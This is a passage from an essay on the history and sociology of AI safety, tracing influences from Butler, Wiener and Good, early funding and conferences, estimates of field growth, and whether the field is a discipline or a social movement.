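But Ruess and Burton also explain why traditional safety engineering can't simply absorb AI safety. It relies on a responsible human who can take over, but the emergency brake has to act faster than a person can. Designers also use AI precisely where they can't describe the surroundings in advance. Ruess and Burton conclude that engineers lack an adequate framework for such systems. Traditional safety engineering therefore provided a problem, jobs and professional standards, but not a method that works for AI.

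The link to Turing is even weaker. He expected machines to outthink people and take control, which is a different worry from a braking system misjudging a cyclist.

### Who cited whom

All these histories depend on claims about influence. A later work may resemble an earlier one only because two people thought about the same problem. A citation shows that the later author knew of the earlier work, but it can be a courtesy, so it helps to ask what the later author took from that work.

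| Earlier work | Later work | Evidence of a link | What the later author took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* | Turing, 1951 | Turing names the book | The outcome, but not the reasoning |
| Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 | Vinge quotes him | The intelligence explosion |
| Omohundro's "drives" | Bostrom, 2012 | Burden et al. say Bostrom elaborated on them | The basis of instrumental convergence |
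| Wiener, 1960 | Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, 2016 | They cite him | A clear statement of the problem |
| Rodd, 1994 | Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016 | A footnote | The earlier date of a phrase |
| Butler, *Erewhon* | Eliot, 1879 | Resemblance, and perhaps an allusion | Unproven |
| Wiener, 1960 | Yudkowsky | Resemblance, which Jonah Sinick pointed out in 2013 | Nothing shown |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Side-effects papers of 2018 to 2022 | Resemblance, with no citation in the three papers examined earlier | Probably nothing |

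Wiener's case shows how an early writer can become important to a field in retrospect. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Sinick noted the likeness between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking when the Singularity Institute was already 13 years old. Three years later, Dafoe and Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly and added that it remained unsolved. That is generous to Wiener, but a problem that remains unsolved after 56 years is not evidence of a growing literature. More recently, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* discussed Wiener's essay just before describing the modern AI safety community, which makes the two look more closely related than the evidence supports.

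People in young disciplines often trace their field back to early figures. Hammarfelt reports that a shared history, usually with a story about the discipline's birth, is a feature of a discipline, and that members rewrite that history as their interests change. Histories of AI safety that begin with Butler in 1863 or Wiener in 1960 are therefore better evidence about the years when people wrote them than about 1863 or 1960.

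People continued to recognise the dangers of advanced AI independently after the Singularity Institute opened. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed them in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to a 2013 MIRI post quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, his analysis agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the basic points but seemed to have been developed independently of their work.

The clearest documented meeting between the engineers and the newer writers came at the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, on 18 September 2018. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), given there, presented a safety argument for systems that learn from rewards and penalties. John Bragg worked for the missile maker MBDA. Ibrahim Habli worked at the University of York, whose mailing list had hosted the quarrel that prompted Harper's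 paper.

Bragg and Habli's argument starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. To support this claim, a developer has to show that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, and that when it can't, it will move safely into a harmless state. The developer also has to say what "acceptable" means, and to whom. On that point, Bragg and Habli discuss Stuart Russell's proposal that a robot should learn human values by observing human choices, and ask whose values it would learn. They also cite work on machine ethics by Bostrom and colleagues, and repeat Yampolskiy's view that machines should be inherently safe and law-abiding.

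So by 2018 some safety engineers were certainly reading Yampolskiy and Russell. The workshop's name even contained "AI safety engineering", Yampolskiy's proposed name for a new field, though the organisers could easily have arrived at the phrase themselves. Bragg and Habli took questions about values from these newer writers, but the structure of their argument and its diagram notation came from safety engineering.

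### Conferences, money and jobs

People most often cite a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a turning point for the subject's institutions. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls it a "landmark event" in promoting safe and beneficial AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016, and a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. *Timeline of AI safety* also lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2015 and the Stanford Center for AI Safety in 2018.

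Before 2013 the main funders of AI safety were two wealthy individuals, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Larger grants followed after Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016. In 2017 it gave 30 million dollars to OpenAI, a company-like laboratory, which was eight times the 3.75 million it gave to MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field. In 2019 it gave 55 million dollars over five years to the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on policy.

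It is hard to say how much of the growth the Puerto Rico conference caused. *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, neural networks were improving anyway, and a meeting of people who already care about a subject may reflect its growth as much as cause it.

In 2021, AI safety had funding but still no conference of its own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* described workshops and panels on AI safety as a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three large conferences on AI in general.

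Burden et al. wrote in 2023 that only hundreds of people worked on AI existential safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has more recent figures in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 |
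| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 |

If both totals are right, the field grew by about 40 per cent a year. Part of the increase may come from better counting, because the estimate depends on a list of organisations that its author compiled with web searches and an AI research tool. The estimate also leaves out people who do safety work alongside something else, such as a researcher who spends half her time testing language models for other purposes, so the true number of contributors is probably larger.

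The non-technical side grew much faster, from a quarter of the total to nearly half. Its count covered 45 organisations, some of which campaign for policies instead of doing research, so the total overstates the number of researchers in the discipline.

### Whether it is a movement instead

Much of this evidence also supports a less flattering view of AI safety, as a social movement that uses research to pursue goals it already had. *Activism by the AI Community* lists the Puerto Rico conference, the Asilomar principles and the new centres as achievements of activism.

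*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful case that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", which shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The groups came together around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. Members then carried these ideas into companies, universities and government.

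Money from sympathisers helped, including from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded many such projects in 2022 through his company's FTX Foundation. The company went bankrupt that year and the fund closed, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong", which suggests that it did not depend on one donor.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) is harsher. It describes AI safety as an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, and repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that its intellectual roots lie partly in eugenics. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether AI safety is a discipline. Statistics is a discipline, though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped found its modern form, were committed eugenicists. A community's origins may still affect which harms its members think worth studying. *Whose Safety?* gives the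 example of AI companies' published safety frameworks, which the companies designed internally without consulting the public.

The sociologists' own theory supports the claim that AI safety is a movement. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) describes such movements as groups that pursue a programme of intellectual change through organised collective action, against the accepted practice of their field. Frickel and Gross expect a movement to arise when high-status researchers object to the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, places to meet recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to outsiders. AI safety had all of these. Russell, a leading AI researcher, argued that his colleagues were pursuing the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy supplied money, the forums supplied recruits, and "Concrete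 Problems in AI Safety" presented the subject in terms that ordinary machine learning researchers could accept.

At least one of the organisers knew the theory. While he was running MIRI, Muehlhauser summarised it in an interview with Frickel (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, 2014) and asked him who might put such research to practical use. Frickel answered that the most obvious market was academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. He said that ideas succeed when their advocates build networks and alliances, and rejected the belief that the best new ideas drive science.

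But Frickel and Gross developed the theory to explain how disciplines and similar groups come into being, so evidence that AI safety is a movement doesn't rule out its being a discipline. Frickel wrote a book on scientist activism and the rise of genetic toxicology. In the interview he also mentioned women's studies, for which universities began to create degree programmes in the 1970s. Hammarfelt likewise says that some disciplines trace their origins to movements outside universities, such as the women's rights and environmental movements.

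A more useful test of a discipline is whether someone who doesn't share the movement's values can check its claims and publish contrary findings. AI safety's record on this is mixed. Burden et al. describe several researchers who challenged the classic argument for AI catastrophe. One group, AI Impacts, examined the history of technology and found that sudden jumps in progress are rare, which weakens a premise of that argument. A discipline should produce this kind of criticism, but a sceptic could reply that many of the critics came from inside the community, and that Burden et al. conclude each time that the case for danger still holds.

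Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to restore some of those strengths. It notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a written code requiring researchers to share their research materials and disclose adversarial testing results, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Such a code would help, but the need to propose one as late as 2026 suggests that the field has no agreed minimum standard for its evidence.

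AI safety still looks most like a movement in how it trains people. Krishnan writes that a new discipline usually begins with a professorial chair, and that formal teaching allows it to reproduce itself. Ahmed and colleagues describe a different route, in which a computer science student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, where she keeps up with safety research in her spare time. She learns AI safety outside her degree, from people who want her to work on it.
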